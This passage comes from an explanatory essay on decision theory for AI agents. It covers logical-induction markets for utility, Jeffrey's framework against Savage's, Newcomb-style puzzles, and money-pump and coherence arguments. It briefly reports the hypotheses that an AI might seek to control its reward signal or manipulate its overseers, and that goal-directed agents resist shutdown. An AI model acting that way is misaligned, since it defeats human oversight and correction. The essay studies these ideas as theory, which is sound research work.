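Traders also enforce the averaging formula. Suppose the price of the plain utility share drops to $5.00 while the other prices stay the same. A trader buys one plain share and sells one of each conditional utility share for a total of $5.40. Whatever the agent does, the plain share pays exactly what the trader owes on the conditional shares, so the trader keeps 40 cents. This works even if no one ever learns what U is.

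The price of a share can also settle without a payout. If the price of utility kept dropping below $4 and rising above $6, a trader could make at least $2 per share each time by buying at the low price and selling at the high one. Garrabrant and colleagues used this argument to prove that the prices of a logical inductor converge. Demski compared utility shares that never pay out to collector's items, which have a market price because people expect others to buy them. Values in such a market are entirely subjective but still become more coherent over time.

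Coherence still allows very different preferences. Another market could price every utility share as if U were 10 − U. The plain share would cost $4.60, pulling the lever would be worth 4, and leaving it alone would still be worth 5. The agent would therefore leave the lever alone, and traders couldn't exploit these prices either. Without feedback, the difference between the two agents has to come from how much money each trader starts with, which Demski treats as a kind of prior.

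The market can receive feedback in several ways. If utility is a sum of rewards, a share can pay out each reward as it arrives, and its price then reflects the rewards still to come. Traders who predict the rewards well grow richer and have more influence on later prices. People can also give the market feedback about cases that haven't happened. Suppose pulling the lever has an even chance of flooding a field, and the market values pulling at 4 with a flood and 8 without one. A supervisor then reports that the outcome with a flood would be worth 0. The value of pulling falls from 6 to 4, and the agent leaves the lever alone without first having to flood the field.

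Demski later argued that an AI needs feedback this broad. Rewards alone cannot rule out the hypothesis that the goal is to control the reward signal or manipulate the people who give it. Likewise, feedback on which statements are true cannot rule out a predictor that uses its predictions to influence events. He therefore wanted people to be able to give feedback on anything the AI has beliefs about, though he did not think this would be enough to make the AI safe.

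The market also provides a version of the reflection principle that London and Mohseni had to assume. If a share costs $5 today and the market expects it to cost $6 next month, a trader can buy it now and expect a profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in one's own reasoning among the properties that follow from the logical induction criterion.

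Demski titled this part of his essay "Utility Is Not a Function". That is true on any given day, because the agent has only prices. In the limit, though, a logical inductor's prices define a probability distribution over all consistent worlds. If a formula defines utility, each of these worlds determines whether utility is above 1, above 1.5 and so on, and therefore its value. So there is a utility function over worlds, though the agent never has to consult it and perhaps no program could compute it.

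In some of these worlds, the button is pressed, but not on any day that anyone could name. These worlds can therefore be assigned the left-over probability in Demski's answer to Kosoy's random program.

### Waiting forever

Demski accepted that an agent of this kind might put off acting forever if waiting had some real benefit. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 10, pressing it after a certain program halts is worth 11, and never pressing it is worth −10. The program will run forever, but there is no proof that it will. If the market prices "the program halts" at 99 cents, waiting is worth 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 10, or 10.79. The agent therefore waits, and it keeps waiting every day if the price stays there.

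No trader can exploit this mistake. A trader who keeps selling shares in "the program halts" risks a cent on each one, and the possible loss grows without limit because there is always a world in which the program halts later. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor learns to expect such programs to keep running for a very long time, so the agent will stop believing that the program will halt tomorrow. But it can remain almost certain that the program will halt some day, which is enough to keep it waiting.

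When the gains from waiting shrink, another of their theorems helps the agent by implying that if nothing ever refutes "I never act", the price of that statement cannot sink to zero. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on shares when the price fell below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never risk more than the dollar, but if the price kept sinking toward zero, they would collect ever more shares that might each be worth a dollar.

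In Wyeth and Hutter's example, acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t and never acting earns nothing. Suppose the price of "I never act" stays above one cent. By step 100, acting earns 0.99, while waiting is worth less than 0.99 because it carries more than a 1 percent chance of earning nothing. An agent that follows these prices will have acted by then. A fear of acting too soon is therefore not enough to make such an agent wait forever, though the hope of a benefit that never arrives can be.

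### Learning only from the action taken

If the agent leaves the lever alone, every bet on "utility if I pull the lever" is void. Suppose pulling is really worth 9 but the market values it at 4. A trader who knows this makes no money from the conditional bet and so gains no influence, and the mistake can last.

It also gets easier to make once the agent is nearly sure that it won't pull. A lever share might then cost a tenth of a cent and a "utility if pulled" share four tenths, which makes pulling worth 4. If the second price rises by two tenths of a cent, pulling is worth 6 and the agent reverses its choice. Demski thought that feedback on the chosen action might still be enough for learning under certain assumptions, which he left for later work. He also suggested asking people to judge the action the agent didn't take.

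A commenter on one of Demski's later essays objected that the market's numbers are expectations rather than desires. Suppose an AI does whatever it expects itself to do. Whether it expects to stand up or stay seated, the expectation comes true, so something other than accuracy has to decide between them. The commenter thought the human brain does this with a separate system that judges expectations as good or bad.

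Demski replied that some reinforcement learning programs also store their values as predictions of future reward, and can still use those predictions to find their way through a maze. This is a good reply for the agent with the lever, because that agent compares two expected utilities and takes the action with the higher one. The reply doesn't apply to an AI that has only predictions of its own behaviour.

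Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with little indication of when. They proved that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days, and they give the example of setting every probability to zero on the 23rd day. The same holds for the prices of statements about utility, so an agent could have terrible values for a year and still meet the standard. This is a serious weakness in a theory of what powerful AI systems should value, since such a system might do irreparable harm within a year.

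The market supplies, at least in principle, two of the things Kosoy found missing from Demski's proposal: a language for events and a rule for updating their desirability. Kosoy's doubts about logical induction still seem right with respect to theorems that could guide action. The existing theorems show that an agent's expectations become coherent and that it learns many patterns in logic, but not that an agent choosing by the price of utility shares will choose well.

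### Preferences without shares of utility

A 2026 series of essays on LessWrong moved logical induction further from utility functions by proposing that an agent's preferences might lie in the order in which the algorithm considers its traders. Every trader gets a turn eventually, but early ones have much more influence on prices. Any order produces a logical inductor, so two agents could meet the same standard of rationality and still differ in what the series calls their character or personality.

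The essay's example comes from Scott Garrabrant, who had described an agent that can take either $5 or $10. With certain traders early in the list, the agent keeps taking the $5, which Garrabrant regarded as a failure. The 2026 essay suggests that the agent simply has a strong preference for the $5, and that a utility function which ranks $10 higher misdescribes it. Changing the order of the traders would produce an agent that takes the $10.

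The proposal is attractive because nobody has to add a utility variable to the market, but it makes preferences hard to tell apart from mistakes. The agent with the lever might leave it alone because an early trader wrongly expects a flood, and the proposal would count that as a preference for leaving it alone. With shares of utility, one can at least ask whether the price for pulling would change if the market learned there would be no flood.

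The essay also acknowledges that the algorithm cannot ignore the traders at the end of the list, because even a trader who gains very slowly could exploit the market in the long run. This is a practical obstacle because an agent can't save effort by deciding which ideas to leave unexamined, although the essay describes such decisions as an important part of having a character. One remedy it suggests for future research is to protect the market only against traders with simple strategies, starting with the simplest, but it does not develop this into an algorithm.

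## Agents that reason about their own choices

In the lever example, the market priced "the agent pulls the lever" at 40 cents, so the agent had a probability for its own action before it acted. Savage's theory doesn't assign probabilities to an agent's own actions. In February 2025, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein based a new case for Jeffrey's model on this difference. Their post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* starts from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world it reasons about and obeys the same laws as everything else, which alignment researchers call *embedded agency*.

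### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues derive two demands from this idea. *Richness* requires a model of an agent to include everything the agent can meaningfully consider, including events about itself. If the agent can think "I will pick up the pen" or "by noon I will be 90 percent sure of rain", those events belong in the model. *Austerity* requires the model to leave out whatever the agent thinks is impossible. An agent that is certain something can't happen shouldn't have to decide how good it would be.

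Savage's theory isn't rich, because it separates acts from states and gives probabilities only to states. An act such as "I go for a walk" therefore never has a probability. The separation also makes it hard to choose the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Savage's axioms are plausible only if acts don't affect how likely the states are, so the smoker's life span, the natural choice of state, is unsuitable because smoking affects it. The theorist needs another state, such as how the smoker's body tends to react to tobacco. But to pick suitable states, the theorist must already know what the smoker believes is independent of the choice, and the theory was supposed to derive such beliefs from preferences.

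Savage's theory also requires a rich set of preferences, because the agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes. Savage called these functions acts, and Broome called the requirement the *rectangular field assumption*. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion acts. One act might lead to a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, and the agent has to rank it even if it thinks nobody could perform it.

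Adding detail to the outcomes makes this worse. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some act must produce it in a state where the weather is cold, which is a contradiction.

The nearest thing in Jeffrey's model to Savage's absurd act is the event "it rains and there is a war, or it stays dry and aliens attack". This event is true if either combination happens, whether or not the weather causes the war or the attack. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, war is worth −1,000, and an alien attack is worth −10,000. Savage's act is worth −5,500. If the agent gives rain with war a probability of one in a thousand, and dry weather with aliens one in a million, Jeffrey's event is worth about −1,009, because it would almost certainly come true through war. If the agent thinks an alien attack is impossible, the event reduces to "it rains and there is a war".

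Savage's theory can work with fewer absurd acts. Many of these are constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, such as a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts, but their theory still assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts.

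A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* thought that Savage's model could be rich too if we interpreted its terms broadly. A state could be anything that, together with the act, determines the outcome, so it could include facts about the agent. This works for the agent's beliefs and habits, but not for the act itself. If "I take the train" were part of a state, the agent would have to consider what happens if it drives in a state where it takes the train.

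### Whether the framework favours evidential decision theory

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish a *framework*, which describes an agent's beliefs and values, from a *rule* for choosing an act. Jeffrey first paired his framework with the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability. This rule is *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, whereas *causal decision theory* judges it by what it would cause. A commenter on Demski's essay suspected that Jeffrey's framework builds in the evidential rule, because it evaluates an act by what the agent would believe on learning that it had performed the act.

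The two rules disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

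Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Under the evidential rule, taking one box has a high value because it is strong evidence that the million is there. Under the causal rule, the chance that the box is full is one half whichever option the agent takes, because the choice can't change what is in it.

| Choice | Chance of the million (evidential) | Value (evidential) | Chance of the million (causal) | Value (causal) |
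|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 | 0.5 | $501,000 |

The philosopher James Joyce defends the causal rule but thinks it needs Jeffrey's framework. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000), he argued that Jeffrey had found the right theory of belief and desire but applied it wrongly to choice. On his account, both rules evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then applying Jeffrey's averaging formula, and they differ only in how the act is supposed. The evidential rule treats the act as something the agent has learned. The causal rule uses *imaging*, which moves the probability of each possibility in which the agent doesn't perform the act to the most similar possibility in which the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, the most similar possibility has the same amount in the opaque box, so the chance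 of the million stays at one half.

Joyce wanted Jeffrey's formula because it gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities. A simpler causal formula weights the result of an act in each state by the state's ordinary probability, and its answer depends on how the states are chosen. With the states "the box is full" and "the box is empty", it favours taking both boxes by $1,000. With the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it favours taking one box by $979,000. In Joyce's version, if the agent supposes that it takes one box, the prediction is right exactly when the box is full, which has a probability of one half. The values are therefore still $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

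The framework doesn't force an agent to use the evidential rule, which needs only the agent's probabilities and desirabilities. The causal rule also needs beliefs about what depends on the act, and Joyce held that these can't be reduced to conditional probabilities of events with no causal content. Jeffrey had hoped to avoid causal notions altogether. A causal agent also doesn't always choose the act it ranks highest. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it takes both boxes even though it would rather learn that it will take only one.

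Richness can supply the missing beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis divided the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts. If the agent can think about these hypotheses, they belong in its collection of events. It can then calculate an act's causal value by averaging the desirability of the act combined with each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. The agent still has to know which of its events are dependency hypotheses.

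The evidential and causal rules may also disagree in fewer cases when an agent knows its own beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Ellery Eells argued that in Newcomb's problem these beliefs and desires are a common cause of the agent's choice and the prediction. If the agent already knows what they are, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so even the evidential rule recommends taking both boxes. The argument fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

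Jeffrey treated "I decide to take one box" and "I take one box" as different events. A decision is *ratifiable* if, once the agent has made it, carrying it out still looks best. Suppose the agent has decided to take one box and is 99 percent sure that the million is there. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision isn't ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take both, it is 99 percent sure that the million isn't there. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so that decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that this test doesn't agree with causal decision theory in every case.

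### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi objected to assigning probabilities to acts while deciding between them, because he thought deliberation crowds out prediction. One reason to doubt such probabilities is that we often measure a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept, and a bet on one's own act can change the probability it is supposed to measure. For example, a traveller who could win a large sum by betting that she will take the train has a new reason to take it.

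This matters more to the evidential rule than to the causal one, because the evidential rule uses the probability of a state given an act, which is usually calculated by dividing by the probability of the act. The causal rule doesn't need this step, but Joyce also defended probabilities for acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is measuring. The liquid still has a temperature, just as the traveller can still have an opinion about what she will do. Elliott likewise argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can have degrees of belief about acts they are still considering.

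### What would have happened

Austerity makes it hard to reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently, since the agent may now be certain that they didn't. Two puzzles show the problems this can cause.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million is certain it is there and can gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent that would do so usually finds only the $1,000.

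In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay had an expected value of $4,950. Now the agent is certain that the coin didn't land heads, so under austerity it can no longer assign a value to the event "the coin landed heads".

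In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defender of austerity argued that its limits on such reasoning are an advantage. The defender imagined someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty, and learns afterwards what was in both. The thought "I should have entered the other room" is useful to this person because they can use it when choosing between the next pair of rooms. Many thoughts about what might have been are lessons for the future, although the defender accepted that some are not.

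A commenter then asked whether an austere agent would get only $1,000 the first time it faced transparent Newcomb, and learn from this to behave differently in later rounds. If there is only one round, the agent has no chance to use what it learned. It can still do well if it hears about the coin toss in advance, because heads is still possible then and it can commit to paying. Austerity makes a difference when the agent first hears of the offer after the toss. People disagree about whether it should pay then, since paying costs $100 and brings it nothing.

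### Possible events with probability zero

Herrmann and colleagues make austerity precise by leaving out events of probability zero. Another commenter replied that such events can be possible. For example, a constant of nature might take any value in some range. Each exact value might have probability zero, yet the constant has one of them.

Bolker's collection includes the event "the constant lies between these two values", but it includes "the constant has exactly this value" only if the agent gives that a positive probability. A physicist whose theory predicts an exact value might do so. In practice, the agent loses little, because measurements only narrow the constant down to a range. The two demands still seem to conflict here, since the agent can think about an exact value that the model leaves out.

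One remedy, which another commenter recommended for its simplicity, is to give up Bolker's theorem and assume only the laws of probability and the averaging formula. Exact values can then be in the collection with probability zero and no desirability. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' definition of richness, which requires desirabilities only "where appropriate".

### The two envelopes

Another objection was about whether "today" can be part of an event. In the example, an agent wakes on seven days. Each day it chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets its choice. On the first day, the money is in a random envelope. On each later day, it is in the envelope the agent didn't choose the day before. The agent can't randomise its choices, and it receives its winnings at the end.

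The commenter who devised the case argued that the agent can't assign any workable probability to the money being in envelope 1 today. If the probability is one half, always choosing envelope 1 should earn $350 on average over the week, but the agent can win only on the first day, so it earns $50 on average. If the agent thinks the money is probably in envelope 2, it will choose that one every day, and the money will usually be in envelope 1. The commenter concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" isn't an event, because it can be true on one day and false on another.

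The argument about probabilities fails if the agent's choice is an event in the same collection. Suppose the agent thinks that today is equally likely to be any of the seven days, and that it will make the same choice on all of them because it can't tell them apart. If it chooses envelope 1, the money is there with probability 1/14, because the chance is one half on the first day and zero after that. If it chooses envelope 2, the money is in envelope 1 with probability 13/14. Before it decides, with both choices equally likely, the overall probability is one half. These three probabilities are coherent, and each choice is worth about $7.14 a day, or $50 over the week. The $350 figure comes from still using one half after the agent has chosen an envelope.

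Under the evidential rule, the agent is therefore indifferent between the envelopes. Under the causal rule, it has reason to switch whichever envelope it picks. Once it has settled on envelope 1, it thinks the money is almost certainly in envelope 2, and if it switches, it thinks the opposite. The same thing happens in Death in Damascus, which involves no memory loss. A man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo at midnight, and Death, who predicts him well, will be waiting in one of them. Wherever he decides to go, he has evidence that he should be in the other city. He can escape this by tossing a coin if Death can't predict how it will land, an option the agent with the envelopes doesn't have.

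It is still unclear what "today" means. One of the post's authors replied that richness covers whatever beliefs the agent actually has, and doesn't determine which beliefs it ought to have. The same author suggested handling "today" with *centred worlds*, which specify a person and a time as well as everything that happens. The commenter rejected centred worlds and wanted the model to include only well-defined events. But a ban on "today" would be hard to limit to the envelope example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses centred worlds to represent acts, because an agent deciding what to do has to think of itself as the person who is choosing now. Without centred worlds or something similar, the model couldn't include "I take envelope 1 now", which is the kind of event richness was meant to include.

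### Control

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann and colleagues don't claim that Jeffrey's framework solves every problem of embedded agency. Its standard form assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and contain no cycles. In a footnote, they add that Herrmann thinks the framework needs more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something.

Suppose a traveller can take the train, which she values at 8, or drive, which she values at 4. She thinks that if she travels, there is a 0.9 probability that she will take the train. By the averaging formula, "I travel" is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4, or 7.6. It would be worth the same if her employer chose for her, with a 0.9 chance of picking the train. The formula doesn't distinguish an act she controls from an event she predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that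 Jeffrey's agent assesses its own options as if from a third-person perspective.

If the choice is hers and she is sure she will choose the better option, she could raise the probability of taking the train to 1, which makes "I travel" worth 8. But then "I drive" has probability zero, so under austerity it drops out of her ranking and she can no longer compare it with taking the train. She can use the framework to choose between the two only if she thinks she might do either.

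Imaging can still evaluate driving, because it can move all the probability to possibilities in which she drives. On a strong reading of austerity, though, she shouldn't consider an act she is certain she won't perform. Joyce's alternative is the principle of *evidential autonomy*, on which an agent that regards itself as free doesn't have to base its beliefs about its own acts on its earlier evidence about what it will do. The traveller may know that she has always taken the train and still treat driving as possible until she decides. This lets her compare the two, but only if she already sees the choice as hers, which Herrmann wants the framework to explain.

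## Must capable agents maximise expected utility over outcomes?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable systems to behave like maximisers of expected utility, even if nobody designs them that way. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the usual argument for this to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. A well-known later version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Together with the conclusion people usually draw from it, the argument has four steps:

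1. A capable agent avoids sure losses, meaning choices that leave it worse off by its own standards whatever happens.
2. An agent can avoid sure losses only if its preferences obey the axioms of expected-utility theory.
3. An agent that obeys the axioms maximises expected utility over outcomes.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes has goals about the world. It therefore has reason to seek power and resources, and to resist people who try to change it or switch it off.

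Alignment researchers call this a *coherence argument*. Each step looks different if the agent values events instead of outcomes.

### Avoiding sure losses

Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

In a less obvious case from Yudkowsky, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver that saves one child, and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save 100 patients. He could save more lives by spending the same money differently. Once he has corrected every mistake of this kind, then apart from complications with items that cost more than what is left of the budget, his choices will look as if he puts a consistent price on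 a life, even if he has never thought of one.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, offers two reasons why an AI would avoid such losses. First, an agent with cyclic preferences pays to go round the cycle and ends up poorer, so competition may gradually select for agents that look like maximisers. Second, reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine adds that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal.

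Both reasons apply only to losses that occur. A flaw in an agent's preferences does the agent no harm if no rival or training task exposes it. Avoiding every loss would also take too much computation. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that a powerful AI may still look coherent to us because its remaining mistakes will be too subtle for us to notice.

If the agent values events, it also becomes harder to say what counts as a loss. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a passenger who paid to fly out and come home. The passenger is back where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. It is a sure loss only if we judge it by final positions and ignore events such as "I spend a week abroad". So an agent can avoid sure losses by its own standards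 and still do things that look wasteful to everyone else.

### A money pump against cyclic preferences

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a version of the first published example, from 1955. A candidate values prestige, so they prefer a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more.

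The candidate starts with an offer of the full professorship. The dean changes it to the assistant professorship for $20, then to the associate professorship for another $20, and then back to the full professorship for a third $20. The candidate ends up with the original offer and is $60 poorer.

A candidate who knows about all three trades in advance can avoid this loss. They foresee that if they take the associate professorship, they will then pay to return to the full one. The second trade would therefore leave them with the full professorship and $60 poorer, which they like less than the assistant professorship they would give up. So they stop after the first trade, with a job they prefer to the one they started with.

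Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a series of offers that works even against agents with foresight. The dean first offers to confirm the full professorship for $20. If the candidate refuses, he offers the associate professorship for free, and if they refuse again, the assistant professorship for free. If they refuse all three offers, they keep the full professorship without paying.

The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant professorship over the full one. At the offer before it, they would take the associate professorship, because they prefer it to the assistant one they would otherwise end up with. So if they refuse to pay now, they will become an associate professor, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. They therefore pay $20 for a position they could have kept for free. Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the negotiation,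 so the candidate never has to rely on a future self that has already acted irrationally.

In Jeffrey's theory, the candidate ranks events such as "I hold the full professorship and have paid nothing" and "I hold the full professorship and have paid $20". Bolker's ranking leaves out events of probability zero, so the candidate can rank the second event only if they give it a probability above zero. If they are certain they would never pay a dean for a job they already have, they have no preference about paying that the dean could exploit.

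Each offer may also change what the agent believes, and therefore how desirable she finds each option. Suppose the traveller who values a punctual trip at 10 and a late one at 0 holds a train ticket. She gives the train a 0.8 probability of being punctual, so the ticket is worth 8 to her. A coach ticket is worth 7. A clerk offers to exchange her train ticket for a coach ticket for a small fee. She takes the offer as a sign of trouble on the line and lowers the probability to 0.5. The train ticket is now worth 5 to her, so she pays and switches. The clerk then offers to switch her back for another small fee. She infers that the trouble is over, raises the probability back to 0.8, and pays. She ends up with her original ticket and has paid two fees, although her preferences were coherent at every moment.

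Gustafsson's rules exclude this case, because the exploiter may not rely on anything the agent doesn't know. If the clerk had announced both offers in advance as a matter of routine, the agent would have learned nothing about the trains from them. A money pump for event preferences must state explicitly that neither the offers nor the agent's own responses can be evidence about how good the options are. Under that condition, the dean can exploit cyclic preferences over events as easily as over outcomes.

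But many events cannot be traded. Someone who prefers rain to snow, snow to sunshine and sunshine to rain violates Bolker's ordering condition, but no dealer can sell them the weather. A bet on rain is no substitute, because winning money when it rains is different from having rain. A forum commenter suggested that the real loss from a cycle is thinking time, since an agent deciding what to aim for could go round the cycle forever. This gives the agent a good reason to avoid cycles among its options, but much less reason to have a consistent ranking of everything it can think about.

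The candidate might also object that the dean has described the options too coarsely. They may be happy to pay $20 for a full professorship in general, but hate paying for one they could have had for nothing. Gustafsson replies that if we could always split outcomes like this, we could excuse any sequence of choices. He allows a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that it is irrational to care about what you could have had.

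Jeffrey's theory has no such restriction, and its collection of events already includes the more detailed ones. However, the desirability of a coarser event is a weighted average of the desirabilities of the detailed events that make it up. For example, the desirability of "I have the job and have paid" is a weighted average of its desirability when the candidate could have kept the job for free and when they couldn't. So a candidate with coherent preferences over the detailed events also ranks the coarser ones coherently. If they still trade in a circle while their beliefs stay the same, they must have been choosing between more detailed events than the dean realised.

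### Preferences with gaps

An agent can avoid cycles and still violate the ordering condition by being unable to compare some options. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, as most people would be between two pots of ten dollars, they would prefer the egg with the extra dollar. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved a *preferential gap*. Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, rules out such gaps.

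The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for them. The owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the owner a dollar poorer. However, the owner doesn't have to make either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the owner never chooses anything they like less than an option they have already turned down, so after swapping the egg for the album, they refuse the egg minus a dollar.

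Thornley proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences, if it knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it foresaw that choice, it would have kept A if it liked both B and C less. Say it likes B less than A, so the policy tells it to take C. Taking C could go against its preferences only if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A, and it would have kept A.

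*There are no coherence theorems* uses "coherence theorems" to mean theorems showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is open to avoidable losses. Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found none that shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not concern losses. Dutch-book arguments concern only an agent's probabilities. The *complete class theorem* does show that an agent can avoid dominated policies, which do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, only by maximising expected utility. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity also relies on completeness, and his arguments for independence and continuity rely on both, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist all three arguments.

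Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Suppose that for any two worlds, there is an amount of money the agent would pay to switch from one to the other. If it never pays more than it gets back on a round trip, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that ruling out cycles isn't enough to make the agent a maximiser. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah had acknowledged, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but thought the definition was odd. He thought the important criticism was that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences in the first place, and that people had already made it in simpler words.

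Another commenter objected that Thornley's agent avoids losses only if it knows the offers, reasons backwards and sticks to a policy, and that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is barely distinguishable from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that with more of them it can behave quite differently from a maximiser.

Thornley's policy makes choices depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson considers irrational. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable AI systems will do, and an AI that can keep track of what it has turned down can avoid the loss whether or not its policy is rational.

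Thornley's assumption that strict preferences are transitive raises a more serious difficulty. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Ryan Doody considers the attractive principle that if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't like it less. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with preferential gaps must violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. Such an agent may therefore have to give up either the principle or part of its protection against money pumps.

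Preferences over events can be incomplete too. Suppose an agent has two ways of valuing things and prefers one event to another only if both agree. On the first, the egg is worth 10 and the album 6; on the second, the egg is worth 6 and the album 10. Adding a dollar adds 0.1 on both. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of them and the album. Each way of valuing things obeys the averaging formula, but the agent's preferences violate Bolker's ordering condition. The agent can also follow Thornley's policy, because "I turned down the egg this morning" is an event it can take into account. So the argument for completeness still fails when outcomes are replaced with events.

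### Averaging and impartiality

Gustafsson defends the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. He thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, and that an argument close to a money pump supports continuity. Bolker's theorem replaces independence with averaging and impartiality, so a coherence argument for event preferences would have to show that violating these conditions also leads to losses.

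It is fairly easy to construct a case where an agent loses money by violating averaging. Suppose a visitor to Los Angeles prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty, but violates averaging by preferring "one or the other" to each museum on its own. They hold a ticket to the Museum of Jurassic Technology, and they pay a dealer a dollar to swap it for a sealed envelope containing a ticket to one of the two museums. When they open the envelope, they find either the ticket they gave up or one they like less, and they have lost a dollar. Foresight doesn't help, because there are no later choices to anticipate.

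If they instead liked "one or the other" less than either ticket, they would pay a dollar to swap the envelope for a ticket to the Getty, even though the envelope was certain to contain a ticket at least as good.

The argument may not hold if the visitor enjoys surprises, because "I open an envelope and find a ticket to the Getty" may then be better than simply having the ticket. Averaging also requires "one or the other" to rank strictly below the better museum. Someone who ranks the two equally might accept the envelope for nothing, but would lose only if it held the Getty ticket, so the loss isn't certain. Gustafsson's stricter standard for exploitation requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The dealer meets that standard only when the envelope contains the ticket the visitor handed over.

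No similar argument seems to work for impartiality. Suppose A, B, C and D are incompatible events, and an agent values A and B at 4, C at 10 and D at 0. It values "A or C" and "B or C" at 7 each, as if A and B were equally probable. But it values "A or D" at 2.7 and "B or D" at 2, as if A were more probable. The agent violates impartiality, yet all its values fit into a single order, and the value of every "or" lies between the values of its parts. It won't pay to go round in a circle, and the dealer's envelopes don't work against it.

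A bookmaker could profit if the agent took bets on A against B at two different odds, one from each comparison. But the agent has to set its odds this way only if its values already come from probabilities, which is what impartiality was meant to establish. So the threat of losses provides the least support for impartiality, the axiom that gives Bolker's agent a single probability function and with it a recognisable form of expected utility.

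### What the theorem gives an agent that values events

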